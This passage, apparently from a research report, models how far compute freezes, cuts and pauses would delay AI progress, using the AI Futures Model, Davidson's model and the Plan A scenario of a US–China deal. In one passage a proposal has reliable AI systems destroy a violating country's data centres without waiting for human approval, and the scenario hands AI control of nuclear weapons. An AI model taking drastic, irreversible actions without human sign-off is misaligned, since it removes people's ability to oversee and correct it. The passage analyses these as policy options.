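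A company might have plenty of room to shift compute from research to final training. According to the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, final training took only a tenth of R&D compute. If such a company lost nine tenths of its R&D compute and divided the rest equally between final training and research, it would cut training twofold and research 18-fold. N would then be 2.4. That is probably too optimistic about how well the company could adapt, because no one knows whether the elasticity holds over an 18-fold cut. The formula also implies that the company would gain from moving compute into final training before any cut. Companies don't do this, so the formula probably undervalues experiments. Still, a regulator that wants the full slowdown would have to control how companies use their remaining chips as well as how many they have.

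### A one-year tenfold cut

N compares a cut with a freeze, so it doesn't measure how far either puts a developer behind one whose compute keeps growing. At N = 6, a developer makes as much progress in a year of reduced compute as it would in two months with its compute frozen, so after that year it is ten months behind where a freeze would have left it.

The true loss is a little larger, because N describes the slowdown after the rate of progress has recovered from its initial drop, and one year is too short for that. On the illustrative baseline, with an elasticity of 0.4 and β = 1.7, the flow equation gives the following gains over the year:

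| Compute during the year | Gain in effective compute (OOM) | Delay at the end of the year (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing (baseline) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Frozen at its current level | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| Cut tenfold | 0.10 | 10.8 |

The developer with frozen compute gains 0.10 OOM in 1.3 months, so in the first year the cut adds 10.7 months of delay compared with the freeze. Progress that year is about nine times slower under the cut than under the freeze. The average slowdown falls to a factor of 7.5 over five years and 6.9 over ten if research effort stays constant, and it would approach 6 sooner if AI systems were speeding up research.

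The frozen developer gains much more effective compute here than the 0.28 OOM in the last section, because it keeps adding computation to the same model at the old annual rate. Its accumulated effective compute equals only about five months of training at the current rate, so another year adds a lot. In the last section, the freeze fixed the size of training runs, so only better algorithms could raise effective compute. An analyst therefore has to account for the freeze and the cut in the same way. Multiplying the last section's delay from a freeze by 6 would mix the two accounting methods.

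A permanent cut delays a capability, relative to a freeze, by (N − 1) times as long as the developer would have taken with frozen compute. At N = 6, a capability that was 18 months away with frozen compute takes nine years, a delay of seven and a half years. A commenter on the post used the AI Futures Project's software model to estimate the effect of military strikes that remove 90 per cent of a leading laboratory's present and future compute and damage the chip supply chain. The estimated delay to superintelligence was about 7.5 years for the United States and China, falling to six months for strikes close to the date when training would have finished. The two 7.5-year figures match by coincidence, but the formula also gives a shorter delay for later strikes, because less progress remains to be slowed.

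### When the compute comes back

Turning the chips back on reverses the first effect of the cut, so progress immediately becomes ten times faster. In the one-year example, the rate rises from about 0.1 OOM a year to 1.05 if the developer gets back exactly the compute it had before the pause. This is slightly faster than the baseline, because researchers have kept improving algorithms and the model they are training has fallen behind what those algorithms can do.

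The later effect depends on how compute grows after the pause. If compute returns to its old level and grows at its old rate, the developer gradually catches up with one whose compute was frozen for the year. The gap between them shrinks from 0.52 OOM on the day the pause ends to about 0.15 OOM a year later, because each year's training soon outweighs all the training before it. In the long run, both the cut and the freeze cause only the delay from losing a year of compute growth. The extra delay from the cut falls mainly on capabilities that were due during the pause or soon after it.

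If companies keep buying chips but can't use most of them during the pause, the recovery is much faster. When the pause ends, the developer has about four times as much compute as it had before the cut, and effective compute initially grows by about 4 OOM a year. This growth slows quickly as the stock builds up, and the long-run delay approaches zero. This is the overhang that critics of a pause describe, and a deep cut makes the jump at the end larger than a freeze does.

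Both cases assume that a developer can easily return its chips to training. This is true if the chips have stood idle in a working data centre or been used to serve customers. If the pause involved dismantling the chips or selling them abroad, the developer would have to replace them, and the lead times for buying chips and building data centres would delay recovery.

### The assumption of one continuous training run

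The flow equation treats AI development as a single training run that began long ago and never stops. But developers often start a new model from scratch, for instance to change its architecture, which resets Q to 0. The post acknowledges this and says a real tenfold cut would probably cause somewhat more slowdown than the simulations show.

In the baseline, a developer that starts from scratch with frozen compute needs about four and a half months of training to get back to its current level. After a tenfold cut in compute, it needs about three years, even though algorithms improve along the way. During a short pause, a developer would keep training the model it has. During a long one, it might have to choose between keeping an outdated architecture and training a new model for years to reach the same level.

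Epoch AI believes that developers can add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run with some engineering effort, which gives the assumption some support. A company could probably do the same with chips that come back after a pause. Epoch AI's nine-month limit on useful runs counts against the assumption, because a developer that waits can start later with better chips and algorithms. But progress is slower during a pause, so developers would gain less by waiting and runs might become longer.

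*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a variant of its model in which developers retrain each new AI system from scratch and, as progress accelerates, use part of their software gains to finish training runs faster. This change did not alter the main conclusion about the size of an intelligence explosion. That is only weak evidence that retraining matters little after a cut in compute, because developers in the variant are progressing faster and faster and can give up some efficiency. A developer left with a tenth of its compute cannot, so for a pause of several years an N above 6 is easier to defend than one below it, unless the company can shift its remaining compute into final training.

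## Including AI systems that do AI research

Research effort comes from human staff and experiment compute, and AI systems now do part of the work too. They write code, run experiments and help researchers decide what to try next, so better systems speed up the search for still better ones. A pause that delays the next system also delays the help it would have given researchers, and the amount of help depends on when the pause starts.

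A small extension of the illustrative baseline shows the effect. Spending and hardware still add 0.6 OOM a year between them. Algorithms add 0.4 OOM a year multiplied by a speedup from AI, which starts at 1 and doubles with every 2 OOM of effective compute. That doubling rate is an arbitrary choice. If x is the number of OOM gained so far, then

growth of x = 0.6 + 0.4 × 2^(x/2) OOM a year

The first 4 OOM now take 2.9 years instead of 4. The table gives the net delay from one-year freezes that start at different points on this path.

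| AI speedup of algorithmic research when the freeze starts | Years from now on the baseline | Delay if compute freezes (months) | Delay if algorithms freeze (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speedup) | 0 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |

A compute freeze causes a shorter delay the later it starts, because by then algorithms supply most of the growth and keep improving, whereas a freeze on algorithms causes a longer delay the later it starts.

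Each delay applies to every capability that arrives after the pause. Growth in this example depends only on the level a developer has reached, so after the pause the developer follows the baseline path from that level, but later. Its effective compute falls further behind the baseline because growth is accelerating, but the delay stays constant.

The example assumes that researchers can use all the AI help they get without needing more chips for experiments. If they can't, a compute freeze causes a longer delay than the third column shows. Two larger models explicitly include this limit.

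### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson modelled the feedback in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as AI that can readily do almost any cognitive task. His best guess was that training AGI takes about 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than training AI that can readily do 20 per cent of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, but he called this gap very uncertain. He started from 20 per cent because AI could reach 5 per cent through a few isolated successes such as driving, while AI that did half of all tasks might already have transformed the economy.

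The model divides research on AI software and on chips into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI systems take over a growing share of them. That share, together with experiment compute and the compute available for running AI workers, determines how much research gets done. The model uses a version of the research law to calculate how much this research improves software efficiency. More efficient software raises effective compute, so AI takes over more tasks.

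This feedback includes chip research. AI systems that exist when training stops could keep helping chip designers, so hardware might improve faster during the pause than its past trend suggests.

With Davidson's settings, the model put AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms then grew faster than he had assumed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, reports that the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The newer data also change the estimated effect of a pause. With Davidson's settings, a pause in 2027 would have come 13 years before AGI, when AI did little of the research, but with the newer data it comes when AI may be doing a good deal of it.

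### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which also produced the tenfold-cut simulations, appeared in December 2025. It combines training compute, experiment compute and human labour with AI contributions to coding and research taste, which is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

The model divides a developer's progress into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, and the second with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers until they reach superintelligence, which the post defines as AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

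Experiment compute limits how much automated coding can increase research effort. By the model's estimates, a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles it. Coding labour alone can't raise research effort more than 15-fold, however many AI programmers a developer runs.

Better research taste can raise research effort further without more chips, because it gets more out of each experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that ideas also get harder to find, which works against this gain. In some simulations, taste improves fast enough that each doubling of capabilities takes less time than the one before, even without extra compute or better coding. In others, the acceleration dies out and the developer needs more compute to reach superintelligence. A compute freeze after Automated Coder would therefore delay superintelligence by years in some simulations and by much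 less in others.

The authors say that only some of the model's parameters are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's predicted date for Automated Coder more than its predicted speed for the later stages.

The AI Futures Project has since changed the model in ways that matter for a pause. The original version set the effective compute for Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. A summer 2026 update added two methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

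An analyst can do a simple version of the uplift method by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The present uplift is uncertain. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which it believed was too low, and an internal survey at Anthropic gave 4. With the other estimates unchanged, Automated Coder is 33 months away if the present uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

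The updated model also simulates the training run of the leading AI system, which makes the later stages somewhat slower and lets the model estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute.

Any calculation of this kind also has to account for AI's existing contribution to growth. The earlier version assumed that human researchers alone would have achieved today's growth rates, then added the effect of automation. It therefore counted part of the speedup twice and gave too early a date for Automated Coder.

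The project's forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Its earlier supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for one, though some of the authors already assumed there would be none. The baseline for estimating a pause's delay has to exclude any government slowdown, because otherwise the estimate is the difference between two slowed timelines.

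### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or 2029

One of the model's authors posted two runs on a forum in early 2026, after a commenter there guessed that AI would progress about a quarter as fast if hardware stopped scaling up. The runs used Kokotajlo's parameters and assumed that experiment and training compute both stopped growing while developers kept the chips they had.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence | Delay to superintelligence |
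|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1.33 years | None |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years | About 3.7 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years | More than 12 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 instead of 2029 lengthens the delay to Automated Coder from about one year to about nine. The author attributes this to the freeze limiting new compute while leaving existing compute in place. In the 2029 run, Automated Coder was 1.2 years away when growth stopped. The developer already had almost all the chips it would have used to get there, and its algorithms were still improving at nearly their old rate. In the 2027 run, the developer was missing more than three years of compute growth.

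Even the late stop slows the final stage threefold, because that stage depends heavily on experiment compute. The author thought the true slowdown might be slightly larger, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, which would speed up the final stage in the baseline.

A late stop delays superintelligence by almost four years but barely delays Automated Coder. An analyst who reported only the delay to Automated Coder would therefore wrongly conclude that the stop hardly matters.

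### Where the fourfold slowdown comes from

The author also reconstructed the 2027 result by hand. Experiment compute was growing about 3-fold a year and human labour about 2-fold, and the model projected that these rates would fall to about 2-fold and 1.5-fold by 2030. The author converted each into growth in research effort:

- Experiment compute: ten times more compute gives 2.5 times the effort, so growth of 2- to 3-fold a year raises effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55.
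- Human labour: the model credits a hundredfold increase in coding labour with a doubling of effort. The author raised this to a tripling to allow for other research staff, so growth of 1.5- to 2-fold a year raises effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2.

With typical values of 1.4 and 1.15, compute accounts for ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15), or about 70 per cent, of the growth in research effort. Without new compute, effort grows at about 30 per cent of its old rate.

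Software progress falls to 30 per cent gradually, because researchers start the freeze with all the compute they already had and only over time miss the experiments they would have run on new chips. The author judged the average slowdown over 12 years to be about twofold, using a graph drawn by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which the author labelled "possibly wrong".

The research law gives nearly the same answer. Under that law, the growth rate of algorithms changes at a speed equal to the growth of research effort minus βg. On the baseline the two cancel, and both equal ln 1.4 + ln 1.15, or 0.476 a year. If the growth of effort falls to 30 per cent of that, then after t years algorithms improve at this fraction of their old rate:

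0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × e^(−0.143t))

The fraction is 76 per cent after one year, 55 per cent after three and 34 per cent after 12. It averages 49 per cent over the 12 years.

In the author's reconstruction, larger training runs supply roughly half of all progress, and the freeze removes that half at once. Software supplies the other half and continues at about half its previous speed, which leaves about a quarter of the old rate. The current central estimates are 0.71 orders of magnitude a year from compute and 0.78 from algorithms, so halving the algorithmic contribution leaves 0.39 of the original 1.49, or 26 per cent. On the illustrative baseline, where algorithms contribute less, progress falls to a fifth of its old rate.

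The reconstruction ignores automation. AI coders would reduce the slowdown by supplying more of the growth in effort, but increase it by making experiment compute scarcer. The author thought these effects might roughly cancel in the 2027 case, but they don't seem to in the 2029 case. With Automated Coder 1.2 years away, the same calculation predicts that the developer needs about 3.5 years to get there, while the full model gives 2.2. Automation and slower compute growth by 2029 probably each explain part of the difference.

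The commenter's guess and the model's result agree, but both rest partly on similar judgments about how much research depends on compute. Another participant in the same discussion guessed that ending chip production worldwide would make timelines only 1.3 to 3 times as long.

### Applying the runs to a pause that ends

Both runs stop compute growth permanently, so they don't directly show the effect of a one-year pause, but the formula above gives an estimate. During the first year of a freeze, algorithmic progress is 87 per cent of normal. If it normally accounts for half of all progress, the developer advances by about 0.43 of a normal year and is almost seven months behind when the pause ends.

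The delay then grows if compute resumes growing from its frozen level. The developer never ran the experiments that a year of new chips would have allowed, so algorithms eventually fall behind by 70 per cent of a year's progress. With training compute a full year behind, the long-run delay is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 years, or ten months. The research law gave a delay of nine and a half months when staff did two thirds of the research and kept growing in number.

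Near Automated Coder, the same pause causes a shorter delay. In the 2029 run, the developer makes 1.2 years of baseline progress in 2.2 years, averaging 55 per cent of baseline speed. If its speed were constant, a one-year pause starting then would leave it about five and a half months behind by the end of the pause. Progress slows further as the permanent freeze continues, so the delay after one year is probably a little shorter.

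An analyst should use the run in which the pause starts about as long before Automated Coder as the pause being studied. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecasts, which the summer update moved slightly earlier, the start of 2027 is about a year and a half before Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder and three and a half years before Lifland's. For a pause starting then, the run labelled 2029 is the better guide on Kokotajlo's forecast, and the run labelled 2027 fits Lifland's. A permanent stop would delay Automated Coder by a year or two on Kokotajlo's forecast and around nine years on Lifland's, although both forecasts come from the same model and organisation.

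### Freezing software while compute grows

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also called Plan A, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The two countries then let capabilities rise mainly through more compute, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

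Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the deal sets the pace. The two governments take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities through the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. Around 2040, if they are confident that the systems are safe, they give the systems control of functions such as nuclear weapons.

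The ten-year delay is therefore largely a choice. An intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, but Astral Codex Ten says this is "just for narrative flow". It adds that if the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them until 2100. The plan avoids a longer delay because the deal might collapse, a country might hide some of its chips (the project expects to trace about 98.5 per cent of them), and dangerous training might become possible on ordinary university hardware.

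If a pause ends on a fixed date, any error in the baseline also causes an equal error in the estimated delay. Plan A delays superintelligence by 12 years if it would have arrived in 2028 without the deal, but by only five if it would have arrived in 2035. This is less of a problem for a pause of fixed length, because the arrival dates with and without the pause move together.

Davidson makes the main objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Compute keeps growing while software progress is held back, so if the deal fails, developers will have far more compute for an intelligence explosion than they would have had in 2030. He quotes the plan's takeoff supplement, in which compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. That is a factor of about 100 by 2033 and a further 100 by 2040.

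The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster, which is close to the reverse of its estimate that a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower. At that rate, a hundredfold increase by 2033 would make the explosion 25 times faster, so one that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. A ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, and it would take less than a day.

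The 2040 figure depends heavily on the slow growth assumed for the later years. If growth in those years is 0.1 OOM a year, the total is 3.4 OOM and the speedup is about 240, while at 0.3 OOM a year the total is 4.6 OOM and the speedup is about 1,600. Both estimates assume that the fivefold rule holds for three or four orders of magnitude beyond any compute that developers have used.

### How much delay survives a breakdown

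A faster explosion recovers some of the time lost to the pause. The calculation resembles Gan's for a laboratory that adds up research while its compute grows. Compute growth of 0.7 OOM a year makes research 5^0.7, or 3.09, times faster each year. Suppose the explosion would have started in 2030 and lasted L years, and that the deal stops it for B years and then fails. Compute grows at the same rate with or without the deal. Superintelligence arrives t years after the start of 2030, where

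3.09^t = 3.09^B + 3.09^L − 1

and the net delay is t − L.

| Deal fails after | Explosion then lasts (if L is 1 year) | Net delay if L is 1 year | Net delay if L is 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 2.3 months | 1 week |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 3 weeks |
| 2 years | 9 weeks | 14 months | 2.7 months |
| 3 years | 3 weeks | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10 years | 1 day | 9 years | 7 years |

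The last row uses 4 OOM of total growth because compute slows after 2033. The explosions last longer than in Davidson's figures because the baseline year includes a year of compute growth.

Developers can make up at most L years, the time the explosion would have taken without the deal, because it can't take less than zero time. A ten-year deal therefore keeps most of its delay even if it ends in the worst way, but a deal that fails within a year keeps little, and almost none if the explosion would have been slow. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than one year at 30 per cent, and less than three years at 60 per cent, so an L of 3 is as plausible as an L of 1.

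Davidson's objection is therefore stronger as an argument about danger than about delay. After three years of compute growth, people would have three weeks, instead of a year, to notice and respond to an explosion. He writes that the harm this adds depends on how risky the explosion would have been anyway. Speeding it up would add little harm if it were almost certain to end in disaster at the old speed. But if compute limits would have prevented a fast explosion, the deal could cause one.

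Algorithms can build up a backlog too. Under Plan A, companies may research new methods but must publish them, and the participating governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could adopt the banned methods at once. If those methods covered half the remaining distance and L were 1 year, a deal that failed after one year would delay superintelligence by three months instead of five and a half. If the deal failed after three years, the banned methods would make almost no difference, because the compute alone would already have shortened the intelligence explosion to weeks.

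### Replies to the objection

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that compute is not the only input and that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If the result of an attempt takes a week to appear, more chips don't shorten the week. Developers would have to avoid nearly every such delay to compress a year of progress into a day. Another commenter argued that current models learn new skills in depth only when a developer retrains them, so AI systems that generate ideas a hundred times faster than people would still wait for the next training run.

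In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the summer update, set a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts, because real AI research has more sequential steps than the model. If an intelligence explosion after a deal broke down had to last at least six months, a deal that failed after three years would cause a delay of 2.5 years instead of 2.1. The extra delay is small, but governments would have six months to react instead of three weeks.

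The plan's solution is to destroy the extra compute. Each country puts its new data centres near the other's territory and needs regular permission signals from the other to keep its chips running. If one side breaks the deal, the other can shut down and destroy the violator's compute. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists this reversibility as one of the plan's four principles.

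If the countries succeed in cutting compute back to its 2030 level, and it then grows at its old rate, there is no catch-up after the deal. The intelligence explosion takes as long as it would have taken in 2030, so the delay equals the length of the deal. If the countries also destroy the chip factories, compute stays at the 2030 level. An explosion that would have taken one year with growing compute then takes about 1.85 years, so a three-year deal causes a delay of almost four years. Both estimates assume that developers haven't kept better algorithms or models from the deal period.

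In Forethought's post, Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors would have to detect a violation within days, because by 2033 the explosion might be over in weeks. The country that broke the deal could copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. Davidson worries most that the other side might not go through with the destruction, because both countries would lose their data centres, as well as the chip factories and robot industries that could rebuild them, and the country that had cheated would still be ahead. He suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval.

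He would rather begin by freezing compute and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later switch to scaling up compute, though this would take time, whereas switching the other way would mean destroying valuable data centres. However, he says that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller ones without it. He is unsure which approach is safer.

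A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan also preferred to restrict compute, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. That estimate seems to depend on starting early. In the freeze runs, superintelligence is delayed by more than 12 years if the stop comes three years before Automated Coder, but by less than four if it comes one year before.

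The estimate can also account for the chance that the deal fails. One of the plan's authors puts the chance that it collapses or weakens seriously within ten years at about 50 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, every failure starts a race with all the compute intact, and a deal that survives delivers the full ten years, then the average delay is just under seven years when L is 1 year and about six when L is 3. Five of those years come from the half of cases in which the deal holds. The average leaves out secret projects. The same author puts the chance that such a project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent.

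## Testing how the answer changes with pause length and scope

Every estimate of delay depends on quantities that nobody knows well, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A sensitivity test shows which of them affect the result most. The analyst calculates the delay for a base case, then recalculates it with a plausible low and high value for each input, changing one input at a time. A rough guess is good enough for inputs that barely change the delay.

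The base case is a freeze on all compute growth. Developers keep their existing chips for both experiments and final training, and researchers keep looking for better algorithms to apply to runs of the frozen size. In the illustrative baseline, compute would have grown by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and algorithms by 0.4.

### Varying the length

If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, it continues at 0.4 OOM a year, and developers recover 40 per cent of the pause whatever its length. If it follows the research law, the frozen-compute solution applies. With β = 1, a three-year freeze works out like this:

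1. Algorithms were growing by 0.4 OOM a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms. Over three years that would be 0.92 × 3 = 2.76.
2. Under the freeze, efficiency rises by a factor of 1 + 2.76 = 3.76, which is 0.58 OOM.
3. On the baseline, effective compute would have grown by 3.0 OOM. Developers recover 0.58 ÷ 3.0, or 19 per cent, and are 2.4 years behind when the pause ends.

| Length of the freeze | Share recovered when it ends, if algorithms don't depend on compute | Share recovered if they do (β = 1) | Delay when it ends (months), first case | Delay when it ends (months), second case |
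|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% | 33% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 40% | 28% | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| 3 years | 40% | 19% | 22 | 29 |
| 5 years | 40% | 15% | 36 | 51 |

The share of each month that researchers recover falls as the freeze goes on, because they face harder problems with the same number of chips. In the first month they recover 40 per cent of a month. After a year they recover 21 per cent of each further month, and after five years only 7 per cent, so by then extending the freeze by a month adds almost a full month to the delay.

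These shares hold only on the day the pause ends, and they fall to zero in the long run if compute resumes growing from its frozen level.

Gan's takeoff scenario gives a check from a model with the opposite assumption, in which compute keeps growing throughout. For a pause of δ years at the start of the 18-month scenario, the scenario ends after t years, where

2^t = 2^1.5 + 2^δ − 1

Putting other lengths into this formula gives a recovered share of 61 per cent for six months, 56 per cent for one year, 40 per cent for three years and 28 per cent for five. The share falls here for a different reason, which is that a laboratory can't make up more than the 18 months the scenario would have taken at full speed, so any pause beyond that length mostly becomes delay.

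The actual length of a pause may also differ from the planned one. In a companion model of two rival countries that pause by agreement, Gan finds that both would voluntarily comply for 18.9 months. They would comply for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never reach an agreement if it cost twice as much. These durations depend on assumed national payoffs, so they are only illustrative, but they are a reason to test an early end as well as the announced one. A five-year compute freeze that collapsed after 18.9 months would leave developers about 14 months behind instead of 51.

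### Varying research difficulty

If the difficulty parameter β is 0.5, developers recover 25 per cent of a three-year freeze, and the delay when the pause ends is 27 months. If β is 1, they recover 19 per cent and the delay is 29 months. If β is 3, they recover 11 per cent and the delay is 32 months. Raising β sixfold lengthens the delay by only five months.

An analyst can narrow the range with a consistency check. To sustain 0.4 OOM a year of algorithmic progress with β = 3, research effort would have to grow by 1.2 OOM a year, or 16-fold. At an elasticity of 0.4, the baseline's compute growth raises effort by less than twofold a year, and adding staff could not plausibly make up the difference, so β = 3 is an extreme case.

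*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the returns to software research, r, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Since r corresponds to λ/β in the research law, setting λ to 0.4 puts β between about 0.1 and 1, with a median of 0.33. Developers would then recover between 19 and 35 per cent of a three-year pause, with a median of 28 per cent. If these estimates are right, assuming β = 1 slightly overestimates the delay.

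### Varying how much of progress comes from algorithms

Suppose total growth stays at 1.0 OOM a year and algorithms supply between 0.2 and 0.6 OOM of it. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, the share recovered in a three-year freeze equals algorithms' share of growth, so it ranges from 20 to 60 per cent. Under the research law with β = 1, it ranges only from 13 to 24 per cent, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

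The contrast is sharper with the current growth estimates, in which compute adds 0.71 OOM a year:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Share recovered in a three-year freeze if algorithms don't depend on compute | Share recovered if they do (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 16% |
| 6-fold | 52% | 18% |
| 10-fold | 58% | 18% |

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input in the baseline, but under the research law it hardly affects how much developers recover. Better evidence about whether algorithmic research needs growing compute would improve estimates of the delay from a long compute freeze more than a better measurement of how fast algorithms improve would.

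Scale dependence is an exception. If algorithms add only 0.05 to 0.14 OOM a year, as the figures of Josephson and of Gundlach and colleagues imply, a three-year freeze recovers 4 to 10 per cent when it ends.

### Varying the catch-up and the distance to the capability

When a three-year freeze ends with β = 1, developers are 2.4 OOM behind the baseline. The delay then depends on how quickly they close that gap, and the effect of catch-up speed depends on how far away the capability is. The table gives the delay in years for capabilities that would have arrived one, three and five years after the pause began.

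| After the pause | Capability due after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows again from its frozen level | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute grows by 1.5 OOM a year until it reaches the baseline | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Effective compute grows by 2.0 OOM a year until it reaches the baseline | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Compute returns at once to its baseline level | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

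A capability that was one year away arrives between 2 and 2.6 years late, depending on the catch-up rate, so a rough guess at that rate is enough to estimate its delay. For a capability five years away, the delay depends almost entirely on the catch-up rate.

The last row requires chips that are already in data centres. If a freeze really stopped chip purchases, developers would have to install about 60 times as much compute (1.8 OOM) to return to the baseline. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion cluster, which exceeds 1.5 gigawatts. The first two rows are therefore more realistic for such a freeze.

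Testing one input at a time can mislead, because what a pause freezes also affects how fast developers catch up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as three pools of possible progress. An explosive takeoff starts once developers have used a fixed total, so if they use less of one pool before then, they must use more of the others. Software is the pool they can use up fastest during the takeoff, so a pause on software research leaves more progress available for a rapid one. In the model, drawing on the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff, which also leaves more software progress unused, raised the peak speed from 24 to 52 OOM a year. The author expects a pause on software to have a similar effect, but calls the numbers illustrative and some of the parameters arbitrary. The direction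 of the effect still matters for a sensitivity test, so an analyst who changes the frozen input from compute to algorithms should also raise the catch-up rate.

### Varying the scope

The grid below gives the delay in months on the day the pause ends, for four pause lengths and four scopes, with β = 1. Under the cap on run size, companies keep buying chips and running experiments, so algorithms improve at their old rate and developers can use them in runs of the permitted size. In the third row, compute is frozen and research effort falls by half.

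| Scope | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | Long-run delay as a share of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on run size alone | 3.6 | 7.2 | 22 | 36 | 0% |
| Compute freeze | 4.0 | 8.6 | 29 | 51 | 60–100% |
| Compute freeze, half of research halted | 4.9 | 10 | 31 | 54 | 80–100% |
| Full halt | 6 | 12 | 36 | 60 | 100% |

In the last column, the lower figure assumes that algorithms don't depend on compute, and the upper one assumes that they do and that compute resumes growing from its frozen level.

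Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations gives some support for the third row. A limit of eight H100 chips per developer, or a limit on total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them at scale did take many chips. But the count gives a small innovation the same weight as the Transformer, and it covers only published experiments, so its figure for the computation behind each innovation is a lower bound. The same limits would also block more innovations in future, because the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s if the trend continues. With an elasticity of 0.4, experiment compute would have to fall by a factor of almost six to halve the speed of research, so a government would have to do much more than freeze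 chip purchases to reach the third row.

For short pauses, scope matters more than length. Extending a cap on run size from six months to a year does not further delay distant capabilities, but replacing a six-month cap with a six-month full halt delays them by six months. Even on the day the pause ends, developers are almost as far behind after a six-month full halt as after a one-year cap.

That result holds less well for pauses of several years, partly because the strict scopes then cause more similar delays. In a six-month pause, halting all research as well as freezing compute raises the delay on the last day of the pause by half, from 4 months to 6. In a five-year pause it raises the delay by less than a fifth, from 51 months to 60, because research on frozen compute has become very slow by then anyway. For long pauses that stop compute growth, the delay therefore depends almost entirely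 on the pause's length.

A five-year run-size cap is also more likely to slow progress than a six-month one, because investors are less likely to keep paying for idle capacity that long. If spending grows half as fast during the cap, the long-run delay is six weeks for a six-month cap and 15 months for a five-year cap, longer than the delay from a full one-year halt. After five years, the cap has held back 3.0 OOM of training compute. At a catch-up rate of 2.0 OOM a year, developers need three years to return to the baseline, because the baseline keeps rising.

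Whether a cap's delay lasts therefore depends on how investors behave, and there is hardly any evidence about that. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could lead to more compute in the world and a faster takeoff later. In its view, the difference between a well-managed slowdown and a naive one is larger than that between a naive one and none. This comparison is about the risk of disaster rather than delay, but the naive pause it describes resembles the top row of the grid.

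Real proposals rarely fit one row. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent the training of dangerously powerful systems by restricting access to computational resources. The result would be closer to the top row if chip makers kept producing while companies waited for access, and closer to the second if production stopped.

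The strictest option from the AI Futures Project, in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers, comes close to a full halt. But the project notes that people could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies could generate training data before the pause to use after it. If these two activities contributed a tenth of normal algorithmic progress, or 0.04 OOM a year, they would shorten the delay from a one-year halt by about two weeks.

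### Ranking the parameters

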